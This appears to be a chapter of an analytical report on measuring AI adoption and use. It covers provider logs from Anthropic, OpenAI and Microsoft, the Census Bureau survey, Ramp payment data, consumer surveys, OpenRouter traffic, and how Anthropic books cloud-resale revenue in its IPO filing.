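To see which companies adopt ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues matched Enterprise accounts to US public companies in a financial database. They kept only a random sample of the matches, "to limit disclosure of commercially sensitive information about OpenAI's enterprise business". After matching to financial years, the sample contained 417 companies with recorded use, alongside 11,784 public companies with no matching account.

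The share of public companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise can't be calculated from these two figures, because the researchers do not say what fraction of adopters they kept. Dividing one figure by the other gives 3.4%, but the share would be nearer 7% if they kept half of adopters and above 25% if they kept a tenth.

The sampling should have little effect on comparisons among adopters, or between typical adopters and typical non-adopters. The median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion, against $210 million for other public companies, and a random sample of adopters gives roughly the same median as the full list. The sampling has more effect on the regressions, in which a company in the top quarter by revenue was 6.9 percentage points more likely to adopt than other companies. Because the regressions include all the non-adopters but only some of the adopters, the estimated gap is roughly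 the real gap multiplied by the fraction of adopters kept. If OpenAI kept half of the matches, the real gap would be about twice as large. The direction of the result still holds, but its size is unreliable.

Sampling the accounts is still a reasonable way for a company to share findings without revealing its customer count.

### One developer, several kinds of use

In the September 2025 edition, education accounted for 3.6% of Claude's first-party API traffic and 12.3% of Claude.ai conversations. Coding's share was higher on the API, by about the same margin. The January edition compared the two channels on more measures, using data from November 2025.

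| November 2025 | Claude.ai | First-party API |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 46% | 74% |
| User hands over the task with little back-and-forth | 32% | 64% |
| Computing tasks | 36% | 52% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Education tasks | 16% | 4% |

The computing shares for Claude.ai (36%) and the API (52%) can't be combined into a single figure without knowing how much use each channel carries, because Anthropic draws a million records from each regardless of its size. The combined share could be anywhere between 36% and 52%. It would be 44%, the midpoint, if the two channels carried equal volumes, and about 50% if the API carried nine times as many records as Claude.ai.

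By June 2026 Anthropic was reporting Claude Code, its coding agent, separately from chat and Cowork, a product in which Claude carries out longer tasks. Opus, which is more capable and more expensive than Anthropic's default model, Sonnet, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. A claim about which Claude model people use therefore means little unless it specifies the channel. Model use also depends on the plan. In February, Opus served 51% of use on paid Claude.ai accounts, which could choose any model. Free accounts probably explain most of the gap between 51% and 10%, although the two figures are also some months apart and the later one includes Cowork.

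Claude Code users also leave more decisions to the model. Anthropic's labelling model rates each conversation's autonomy from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher. The gap was still 0.26 points when both products used Sonnet, so the choice of model explains only a smaller part of it. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the difference to people delegating more on the same kind of task. To produce a blog post, the median user of chat or Cowork went through 13 rounds with Claude, while the median Claude Code user typed a single prompt.

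Programmers who are comfortable handing work to an agent may choose Claude Code because it is built for that, so these comparisons don't show that moving a given person to it would make them delegate more. Whatever the cause, a study of chat alone would show people working alongside Claude and would largely miss the sessions in which they leave it to work on its own.

In the report on scientists, the apparent mix of research fields and tasks varies widely by product. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), a Chinese news report, computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers, but computer science accounted for 11.9% of research sessions on chat and Cowork and 32.7% on Claude Code. Data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions on chat and Cowork and 48.1% on Claude Code. Weighted by the number of sessions, about 129,000 for chat and Cowork and 78,000 for Claude Code,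 the average for data analysis is 39%. That average is valid for the two groups combined only if Anthropic sampled both at the same rate.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) indicates that the sampled sessions came from the consumer side of Anthropic's business. If so, they leave out scientists whose university or company buys access for them, which could affect some fields more than others.

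### Did people's use of Claude.ai become more varied?

In its March edition, Anthropic (2026) attributed the fall in the ten most common tasks' share of Claude.ai use partly to coding moving to the API, mainly through Claude Code, and partly to a change in what people asked about. The published shares allow a rough test of how much of the fall the move could explain.

| | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
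|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten tasks, Claude.ai | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| Top ten tasks, first-party API | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Computing tasks, Claude.ai | 36% | 34% | 35% |

The ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November and 19% in February. If the only change was that some coding conversations left Claude.ai, and all of them belonged to the top ten tasks, then about 6.2 of every 100 November conversations left, since (24 − 6.2) ÷ (100 − 6.2) ≈ 19%. This is a minimum, because the eleventh most common task would replace any that dropped out of the top ten, so more conversations would have to leave to lower the share to 19%.

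If coding conversations that made up 6.2% of all Claude.ai conversations had left the app, computing's share would have gone from 34% to about 30%. It was 35% in the March edition. On those numbers, coding work leaving the app can't be the main cause of the fall, unless the remaining users brought new coding work of other kinds.

The same edition also says that computing's share of Claude.ai had decreased by 18% since August. An 18% fall from August's 36% gives just under 30%, almost exactly what the simple migration story predicts. But this conflicts with the edition's 35% figure, since a share that had fallen by 18% to reach 35% would have started at about 43%. Anthropic may have calculated the two figures on different bases. The January edition has a similar discrepancy. Its first chapter puts computing at 34% of Claude.ai and 46% of the API, while its second puts it at 36% and 52%. Using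 one chapter's figure for one month and its counterpart for another can create or remove a trend of several points.

Anthropic's other explanation is a change in the mix of users. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations while personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and work stayed at 46%. Students in some countries were on winter break, and a wave of sign-ups in February brought in more casual users. Both sampled weeks ran from Thursday to Thursday, so weekends, when personal use always rises, do not explain the increase in personal use.

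The shift of seven points of use from coursework to personal conversations can't account for the whole five-point fall in the top-ten share either. It lowers that share by 7% of the difference in concentration between the two kinds of use. To produce the whole fall, the top ten tasks would have to make up a share of coursework about 71 points higher than their share of personal use, which is very unlikely because most of those tasks are related to coding. Even a large difference of 30 points would explain only about two of the five points.

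Most plausibly, routine bug-fixing moved to Claude Code while newer users brought a wider range of requests, some of them technical, so computing kept its overall share but spread over more tasks. Some of the apparent diversification would then be a change of channel, but the published shares don't support the claim that most of it is.

When coding work moves from chat to the API, the change in records overstates the number of jobs that moved. A job that was one conversation in the app can become dozens of API records, because Claude Code splits its work into small calls and Anthropic labels each separately. According to Anthropic, the top ten tasks' share on the API barely changed when the coding work arrived because these calls fell under many different tasks.

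The share of coding in a chat app can fall while the amount of coding there grows. *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that technical help fell from about 12% of messages to 5% over a year, and suggests that programmers were moving to the API and to coding agents. But consumer messages grew from 451 million a day in June 2024 to about 2.6 billion a day in June 2025. Applying the two shares gives roughly 54 million technical messages a day at the start and 131 million at the end, so technical use of the app more than doubled. Anthropic publishes no conversation counts alongside its shares, so the same could be true of coding on Claude.ai.

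Later editions will not easily extend this series, because in June Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and reported chat together with Cowork. The change breaks the record just when coding was shifting fastest. Continuous sampling should, however, prevent a problem like February's, when one unusual week during winter break represented a whole season.

### Microsoft's several Copilots

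Microsoft's studies, unlike the others, distinguish what the user is trying to do from what the chatbot does in reply. Someone who asks how to mend a printer wants to repair equipment, but the chatbot is giving technical advice. *Working with AI*, by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, labels both, and in 40% of the conversations the two sets of activities had nothing in common. A study that used one label would have to choose between them, and its estimate of which jobs AI "does" would depend on the choice.

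"Working with AI: Measuring the Occupational Implications of Generative AI" ranks occupations by how well AI could help with them, based on conversations from Bing Copilot, a free chatbot attached to a search engine. People most often wanted information and help with writing, as would be expected on that channel. Programmers at the time had GitHub Copilot, a separate Microsoft product whose logs were not part of the study. The ranking therefore reflects a channel that few people would use for large software projects.

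*It's About Time* shows that use can differ by device within one product. Health was the leading topic on phones in every month and at every hour. On desktop computers, work and career overtook technology as the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. If people move from desktop to phone, the product's overall mix will shift towards health even if nobody changes what they ask on either device, a smaller-scale version of the Claude.ai problem.

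*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how employees use Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Chatterji and colleagues cite it as one of the two papers closest to their own. It is the natural counterpart to their Enterprise data, since both cover employees using a chat assistant that their employer pays for. None of the three Microsoft studies covers GitHub Copilot, so they provide little evidence about how people write software with Microsoft's tools.

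### What the logs can show that a survey can't

Logs record what people did, when they did it and how much, details that people often misremember. The June edition of the Economic Index found that requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. Questions about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and dropped sharply on April 16. A yearly survey would show that some people use AI for cooking and tax, but would miss these hourly and daily changes.

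Provider logs record quantities that few users could report, such as how many tokens a conversation used. Anthropic found that conversations about the tasks of marketing managers used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens as those about the tasks of editors. Better-paid work tended to use more tokens, with some large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

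Logs are also good for measuring how heavily different groups use a product, if the provider knows who the users are. Chatterji and colleagues had job titles for many of the employees in their sample. Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same firm, and executives sent fewer. The titles were incomplete, and the researchers had no count of all the employees in each role, so they could compare active users but not calculate what proportion of trainees used ChatGPT at all. A survey can estimate that proportion because it also reaches people who don't use the product.

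Surveys and usage logs work best together when they cover the same people. In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying Claude users and linked about 9,700 of the responses to samples of the respondents' sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude for many things besides managing, and a reader with only the logs would have concluded that few managers use it.

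Logs are also large enough to track rare uses. In the API sample for November 2025, 0.47% of records involved writing personalised sales emails to other businesses. That is about 4,700 records in a million, enough to follow from one edition to the next. In a survey of 5,000 people, a use that rare would turn up about 24 times, and the margin of error would be too wide to show whether it had grown by a third.

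There is often nobody who could fully answer a survey about API use, because software sends the requests automatically. Between November 2025 and February 2026, automated sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled its share of Anthropic's API sample. Once a company has set up software to research sales leads and write to them, employees don't need to type prompts or even know how many requests the software sends. The person who approved the system could describe its purpose, but the only full record of its requests is in the logs of the company that runs the software and those of the model provider.

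## Surveys, payment records and other outside measurements

Unlike a provider's logs, data from users or from the companies that handle their payments and traffic can show which companies use no AI and how much of a customer's work goes to a rival's model. Most of these measurements don't require the developer's help, but each misses some channels.

| Measurement | What it counts | Main things it misses |
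|---|---|---|
| Government business survey | Firms that say they use AI | AI that the respondent doesn't know about; how much each firm uses |
| Card and invoice records | Firms that pay an AI vendor | Free tools, personal accounts, AI bundled into other software |
| Buyer survey | Spending by vendor, as managers report it | Consumers; spending outside the manager's view |
| Consumer survey | People who say they use or pay for an assistant | Automated use through APIs |
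| Routing service's records | Tokens sent through the router | Traffic sent straight to a developer or cloud platform |
| Web-traffic estimates | Visits to chatbot websites | Phone apps, APIs, assistants inside other products |
| Open-weight download counts | Requests for a model's files | All use after the download |
| Customers' own records | Tokens, requests or credits | Token counts for many chat products |

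### The Census Bureau's change of question

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey provides the closest thing to an official AI adoption rate for the United States. It asks businesses with employees whether they used AI in the last two weeks. A firm can answer yes whether its staff use a chatbot, a cloud platform or a downloaded model, so in principle the survey covers every channel. But a bakery that uses ChatGPT to write its menu counts as much as a bank that runs thousands of agents. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17% to 20% of all firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, compared with 37% of firms with at least 250 employees.

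Until November 2025, the Bureau asked firms about AI used "in producing goods or services". A firm whose staff used a chatbot only to draft emails could correctly answer no. On November 17, the Bureau began asking about AI in "any business function". The share of firms answering yes was about 10% in the last readings on the old question, 18% in the first reading on the new one, and about 22% by July 2026.

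Joining the two series makes adoption appear to more than double in nine months, but about eight points of the 12-point rise came when the question changed. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted a trend to the old question alone and found that adoption rose by 4.4 points a year from August 2024. At that pace, adoption would have risen by half a point in the six weeks between the last reading under the old wording and the switch to the new one. Poleg therefore charts the two wordings with a visible break between them. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) mention the change in a note under their chart, but the note is easily lost when someone copies the chart.

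Rescaling the old series doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the method. Suppose an early reading on the old question was 4%. Multiplying it by 1.8, the ratio of 18% to 10%, gives about 7%, while adding the eight-point difference gives 12%. Choosing between them would require data from firms that answered both wordings at the same time.

It isn't clear whether adoption sped up after the change. On the new, broader question, it rose four points in eight months, or six points a year, up from 4.4 a year. But it started from a higher base, and relative to that base it rose more slowly than before.

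The new wording should also catch more of the AI built into software that firms already use. In the Bureau's test interviews, quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, some respondents who first answered no turned out to use AI in hiring or project management, or to use "AI tools provided as part of software workflows". But the person filling in the form still has to recognise a feature as AI for it to be counted.

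Use through personal accounts is harder to measure. The Census Bureau asks about the business, and an owner may not know that an employee pastes customer letters into a free chatbot, or may not regard it as the firm's use. The survey therefore probably understates use. Asking workers directly avoids the first problem, and the Federal Reserve staff compare the Census series with the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals.

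### What card and invoice records show

Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, publishes a monthly AI Index based on its customers' payments. Its software reads the merchant names and line items on receipts and bills, and a firm counts as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. By late 2026 the sample covered more than 85,000 US businesses, and Ramp reported 55.9% adoption for September.

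The method leaves out free tools and the personal accounts that employees use for work. It can also undercount bundled AI. Google includes Gemini in its Workspace office plans, so a firm that uses Gemini every day may show only a Workspace bill. Ramp found that 4.3% of businesses paid for Google's AI in December 2025, compared with 36.8% for OpenAI, and warned that its Google figure was probably too low. Cloud resale may cause a similar error, since a firm that buys Claude through Amazon gets its bill from Amazon. Whether Ramp counts that firm as an Anthropic customer presumably depends on how detailed the bill is.

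Small changes in method can change how vendors rank. In May 2026, Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that 34.4% of businesses on Ramp had paid Anthropic in April, and 32.3% had paid OpenAI. Ramp then adjusted its method to capture more enterprise spending. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* gave May figures of 41% for Anthropic, up 2.5 points, and 39.5% for OpenAI, down 0.1. Subtracting those changes gives April shares of 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI, so under the new method OpenAI was still ahead in the month for which Axios had reported Anthropic in the lead. The adjustment added about seven points to OpenAI's April share and four to Anthropic's, so the old method had been missing more of OpenAI's enterprise customers.

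These percentages are not market shares, although people often quote them that way. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) concluded from the April data that Anthropic "now sells more" AI to businesses, but also noted that Ramp tracks which providers a firm pays, not how much. Many firms pay both companies. *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), by Ramp's lead economist Kharazian, reports that 19.5% of businesses paid Anthropic and 35.9% paid OpenAI in January 2026. Kharazian put the overlap at 16% of businesses, so about 39% paid at least one. Spending also varies widely: in September the median firm paying for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month, while the median among the top 1% spent about $9,568, roughly 600 times as much.

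Payment figures can also change after publication as more payments arrive. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that spending per employee among the top 1% of firms fell 9.7%, from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August, and discussed falling prices and summer holidays as possible causes. It warned that the figures could change. The index later showed $8,568 for August, above the July figure.

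### Why Ramp and the Census Bureau disagree

In December 2025 Ramp reported that 46.6% of businesses used AI, while the Census Bureau's reworded survey question gave 18%. Ramp had argued for nearly a year that the official figure was far too low, and the rewording partly supported Ramp's argument.

| | Ramp | Census Bureau | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025, old Census question | 45.0% | about 10% | 35 |
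| December 2025, new Census question | 46.6% | about 18% | 29 |
| Spring 2026 report | 50.4% | 18.9% | 32 |

The first Ramp figure is for November, calculated from the 1.6-point rise that Ramp reported for December. The new question raised the Census rate by eight points, slightly less than a quarter of the original gap.

Ramp leaves out free tools and bundled software, which the Bureau counts. These omissions can't explain the rest of the gap, because they lower Ramp's figure. If both had measured the same firms and every respondent had answered accurately, Ramp's figure would have been lower than the Bureau's, setting aside firms that paid for a subscription nobody had used in the last two weeks.

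Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) describes the company's customers as more "tech-forward" than typical US businesses. In September, 50% of Ramp's small businesses paid for AI, while only 37% of firms with 250 or more employees told the Census Bureau in the spring that they used it. Even in accommodation and food, the sector with the lowest rate in Ramp's list, 33% paid for AI, higher than the Census rate for the whole economy. The dates and size classes don't match exactly, but a different mix of sizes or sectors alone is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. A restaurant that has chosen Ramp probably differs from other restaurants in ways that make it more likely to buy AI.

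Some of the gap probably comes from firms underreporting AI use to the Bureau, as its own interviews suggest. Ramp (2025) claims that corporations use AI "even if they tell the Census Bureau they aren't". Showing that would require both measurements for the same firms, for instance by asking Ramp's customers the Bureau's question. Ramp also argues that true adoption is probably higher than its figure because its data miss free tools. That is a good argument about Ramp's customers, but not about US businesses in general, because the bias in Ramp's sample overstates their adoption. The national rate is probably between the Bureau's figure and Ramp's.

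### What buyers and consumers report

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveys the people who choose AI models for companies and estimates each developer's share of spending. Buyers can report that their company uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, so this kind of survey can cover cloud resale that might appear under Amazon in payment records. The results depend on whom Menlo asks. A head of engineering may know the API bill well but know little about what the sales team spends on chat subscriptions, and a survey made up mostly of engineers would favour whichever developer is strongest in coding. Because Menlo gains if Anthropic looks strong, its recruitment and weighting of respondents deserve more scrutiny than usual, though its investment doesn't make the estimates wrong.

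Consumer surveys can include the personal accounts that business payment records miss. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US adults in June 2026 who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou works at the company Profound and recruited respondents through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
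|---|---|---|---|
| Users who pay personally | 25% | 23% | 8% |
| Users with a plan from work or school | 7% | 11% | 20% |
| Share of paying users who pay for themselves | 79% | 67% | 28% |

In this sample, 79% of paying ChatGPT users pay out of their own pocket, compared with 28% of paying Copilot users. A record of business payments would therefore miss most of the paying ChatGPT users but could in principle capture most of the paying Copilot users. Some of the people who pay for their own ChatGPT account presumably use it at work, and Ramp says it can't see that use.

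A survey can also cover one person's use of several providers, which no single company can see in its own logs. Zou found that about 43% of users deliberately send different tasks to different assistants. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users, but it was the first choice for 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%.

The estimates still depend on which population Zou weights the sample to match. Weighted to match AI users by age and education, 58% of respondents have ChatGPT as their main assistant and 25% have Gemini. Weighted to match all US adults, the figures are 52% and 31%. Zou makes a sound case for weighting to AI users, since adults who don't use AI have no main assistant, but weighting to all adults would have cut ChatGPT's lead by about a third. Members of an online panel may also be more willing than other people to pay for software, and weighting by age and education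 wouldn't correct that.

### Routing services

OpenRouter customers can use a single account to send requests to hundreds of models from competing developers. OpenRouter records the model, the number of tokens and the billing country for each request, so it can compare models across developers, which no single developer can do. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic and reported that open-weight models had reached about a third of it by late 2025. Most of the researchers work at OpenRouter, and the others work at the venture capital firm a16z.

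The OpenRouter sample is tiny compared with total AI use. Google reported 13 times as many tokens as it contains in one month of 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put OpenRouter at just under 1% of the market for running language models. At 1% coverage, the limits described earlier for partial figures are too wide to be much use. If a third of OpenRouter's tokens go to open models, the open share of all tokens could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.3%.

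The estimate is useful only if OpenRouter's customers resemble other AI users, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. A firm that has settled on one developer can buy from it directly, so a router probably attracts people who like to switch models or want cheap ones. Aubakirova and colleagues call their data a "representative" cross-section, but also say it does not cover enterprise use, locally hosted models or closed internal systems. More than half of the open-model tokens went to roleplay and storytelling, which are unlikely to be major uses at a bank or an insurer.

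The task categories come from an even smaller sample. OpenRouter classifies about 0.25% of requests, using the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, and only for customers who agree to the analysis in return for a discount. If an agent begins every request with the same long instructions, those characters may not include the task.

Open models also have a smaller share of spending than of tokens. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. If every open token cost a tenth as much as a closed one, open models with a third of the tokens would receive only about 5% of the spending. The paper also uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, a channel that OpenRouter's data doesn't cover.

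Despite these limits, OpenRouter's numbers are widely used. The company says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has used OpenRouter's request counts to measure adoption, and that Reuters has used its market share figures.

Ramp has tried to measure the use of open models through payments. In August 2026, 3.6% of its businesses paid a routing platform. Ramp reasoned that the true share using open models was lower, because routers also offer closed models. But a firm that runs open models on its own servers doesn't pay a router, so the true share could also be higher.

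### Website visits and downloads

Analysts compare chatbots using estimates of website visits from firms such as SimilarWeb. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that SimilarWeb's estimates cover visits to a chatbot's website but not use of its app. If people move from the browser to the app, measured traffic falls even if their use stays the same. The ChatGPT app was the most downloaded app of the year to September 2025, with 1.9 billion downloads, so a good deal of use may have moved from the browser. Web traffic also excludes use through APIs and cloud resale.

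App downloads are a poor measure of active use. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, fewer than half the number of downloads in the previous 12 months, partly because some people stopped using the app and others installed it on more than one device. Time spent in the app is more informative. Epoch AI put it at 17 minutes a day for ChatGPT users in November 2025, up about 6% since March, and about 11 minutes for Gemini users, up roughly 120%. But time can't be converted into tokens, because a minute in which a reasoning model writes pages of hidden text counts the same as a minute of light chat.

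Many of the downloads counted for open-weight models may not involve people. An automated test that fetches a model's files 50 times a day adds more than 18,000 downloads a year, while a bank that fetches them once and runs the model for 10,000 employees adds one. The 900 million downloads that Google reports for its Gemma models could therefore reflect very heavy use or mostly automated traffic. Download counts are still somewhat useful, since a model that nobody downloads has no users, and a sudden rise may show that developers have become interested.

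### Customers' own records

Companies that use AI can also keep their own records, but their quality depends on the channel. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, the white paper on corporate emissions accounting, compares what customers can see in each. Developers' own APIs report token counts, the model used and what the provider cached, but little about where the model ran. Cloud platforms also record the region. Chat assistants and coding tools provide much poorer token data.

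A company with poor token data has to estimate its emissions from invoices, which can be badly misleading. The white paper estimates that its imaginary company, which spends $100,000 on APIs, emits 13.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent based on the invoice alone, but 5.4 tonnes based on its token counts and the region of its servers. The invoice estimate is higher because it relies on an average for the whole data-processing industry, and leading AI models cost more per unit of electricity than that average implies.

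Pooling customers' records can give a better picture of spending by vendor than counting payers. Ramp pools records from firms that connect their AI accounts to its token-management product. In the week ending October 23, 2026, Anthropic received 60.5% of these firms' token spending and OpenAI 35.1%, a gap of 25 points, whereas in September the two were only three points apart in the share of businesses paying them. The pooled data are probably strongest for APIs, given what the white paper found, so a firm that uses OpenAI mainly through ChatGPT subscriptions may contribute little to OpenAI's share. Ramp says the sample doesn't represent all of its customers' AI spending. Payments are also a poor guide to growth in use. In the same records, spending on tokens rose 8.9% from the same week a month earlier, while the number of tokens rose 37.1%.

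## Revenue and prices: cloud resale and private contracts

Revenue figures cover some use that token totals and studies of logs leave out. If a bank buys Claude through Amazon, its requests don't appear in Anthropic's studies of what people do with its models, but its payments appear in Anthropic's accounts. Revenue figures miss use by free users and the developer's own staff, who pay nothing. They also depend on how much of a sale through another company the developer counts as its own revenue.

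Anthropic's stock-market listing made its accounts public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, is dated October 26. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the first version's accounts ran to June 30 and that a November 2 amendment added the third quarter. The 2026 figures are unaudited. According to Anthropic (2026), the SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, and the company priced its shares the same day.

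### How Anthropic books a sale through a cloud platform

When a company uses Claude through its Amazon account, Amazon adds the charge to the company's cloud bill, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Google and Microsoft sell Claude in the same way, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that the platforms kept about 16 cents of every dollar in 2025, which would leave Anthropic about $84 of a $100 sale.

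Under gross reporting, Anthropic's revenue from the sale is the full $100, and the $16 fee is an expense. Under net reporting, its revenue is the $84 it keeps. Anthropic reports gross revenue and puts the fee in an expense line called "sales, marketing, and partnerships".

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Fee recorded as an expense | $16 | none |
| Left to cover all other costs | $84 | $84 |

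Reporting revenue after partner fees instead of before them changes revenue but not profit in dollars, so it changes any ratio that includes revenue. Anthropic's operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 was 4.3% of its gross revenue, and would have been about 5.1% of revenue after partner fees.

Where the accounts record the partner fee also affects how profitable each sale looks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving customers, which excludes partner fees. After partner fees and marketing, Anthropic kept 66 cents.

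Cloud partners were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025, Reuters reports, but brought in only 47% of that year's revenue. The difference may arise because customers who buy directly pay sooner. Claude.ai subscribers, for instance, pay by card at the start of the month.

### Principal or agent

Under US accounting rules, a company must report gross revenue if it is the principal in a sale, meaning that it controls the service before the customer receives it. It must report net revenue if it is an agent, meaning that it arranges for someone else to supply the service. The signs of control listed in the rules include being responsible for delivering what the customer bought, bearing the loss on supplies the company has paid for but cannot sell, and being able to set the price. Applying them takes judgement, and two companies can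 weigh them differently. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna describes the test as a matter of who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product.

Anthropic has a good case for being the principal. It sets the prices and delivers the service, and it contracts directly with the customers, according to Reuters. It also carries a risk much like holding unsold stock, because it has promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for computing capacity and must pay for much of that capacity even if it goes unused.

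The case for treating Anthropic as the principal is weakest on delivery. Under Amazon's April 2026 terms for Bedrock, the developer received no logs, so it is a little odd to say that Anthropic controls the service. A principal may still have another company do the work on its behalf, as long as the principal directs what the customer gets. The contracts that would show how far Anthropic directs Amazon are private.

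In its preview of the listing, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, the analyst firm Futurum Group expected the SEC to look hard at this question. The revenue figures don't appear to have changed as a result. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, after the November 10 amendment. That equals the first-half figure from October plus the third quarter, so Anthropic had not restated the first half. This is weak evidence that the SEC's staff accepted the treatment, but it isn't an endorsement. The cover of the last amendment before pricing states that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

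### Anthropic's revenue before and after fees

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* lists Anthropic's revenue by year and the share that came through the cloud platforms. Multiplying the two gives the revenue from cloud sales.

| Period | Revenue (gross) | Share through clouds | Cloud sales | Partner fees | Revenue after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million | | |
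| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million | | |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion | $351 million | $4.24 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion | $2.7 to 2.8 billion | about $13.5 billion |

The 2025 fee is a calculation by Reuters. Taking it off lowers that year's revenue by about 8%.

Anthropic's fees to channel partners in the first half of 2026 were between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion. This range is derived, because Anthropic stated only how much the fees had risen. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*, quotes the S-1 as attributing the growth of the sales, marketing and partnerships line mainly to "a $2.7 billion increase in fees paid to channel partners". The whole line was $120 million in the first half of 2025, so fees in that half were at most $120 million. Subtracting the 2026 fees lowers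 revenue by about 17%, twice the reduction for 2025.

News reports have both overstated and understated this number. Hindustan Times' summary gives the fees as $3.2 billion, which is the whole expense line, including advertising. Haranas' headline gives $2.7 billion as the amount Anthropic spent on partners, but that figure is the increase.

The fees grew much faster than the cloud sales, from 16% of those sales in 2025 to about 35% in the first half of 2026. Had the rate stayed at 16%, the fees for that half-year would have been about $1.3 billion. One possible reason is that "channel partners" covers more than the three clouds. Hindustan Times describes them as a group that includes the cloud providers, so some of the money may have gone to other resellers. Another is that the clouds took a larger share of each sale. If a platform's fee were a share of the profit, for example, it would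 have risen steeply as serving costs fell. Tom's Hardware calculates that the share of revenue left after serving costs rose from 12% to 85% in a year. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

Fees rose enough to change the trend in the clouds' share of Anthropic's revenue. On gross figures, that share edged up from 47% in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026. If all the fees went to the clouds, their share of revenue after fees fell from 43% to 38%. The gross figures measure how much of customers' spending on Claude goes through the clouds, while the net figures measure how much of the money Anthropic keeps comes that way, provided the assumption about who received the fees holds.

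The 48% is also a rough estimate of how much use Anthropic's Economic Index misses, since no edition covers cloud resale. Measured by customer spending, the Index covers at most 52% of Claude use, and less once business seats and private contracts are excluded. If coding made up half of the spending within that 52%, its share of all spending on Claude could be anywhere from 26% to 74%.

### The dispute with OpenAI

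McKenna told Axios that OpenAI counts only the portion it keeps from some partner sales, so it may count others in full. Sales of its models through Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, are presumably counted the first way. Suppose OpenAI keeps $20 of every $100 spent on its models through Azure (an invented share) and counts only that. Then $100 spent on Claude through Amazon would add $100 to Anthropic's revenue, while $100 spent on an OpenAI model through Azure would add $20 to OpenAI's.

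OpenAI told its investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, Reuters reported in June 2026. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice and is the principal in these sales. OpenAI's figure was right for 2026 if the fees don't belong in revenue, but it would have been too high for 2025, when the fees were about a third of a billion dollars.

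The companies' real disagreement is over that last condition. The accounting rules apply to each contract, and the two companies may have very different contracts. A platform that passes on 84 cents of each dollar looks like a sales agent. One that kept 80 cents, as in the invented Azure example, would look more like the seller, with OpenAI as its supplier. Both companies could therefore be following the rules and still publish revenue figures that shouldn't be compared directly.

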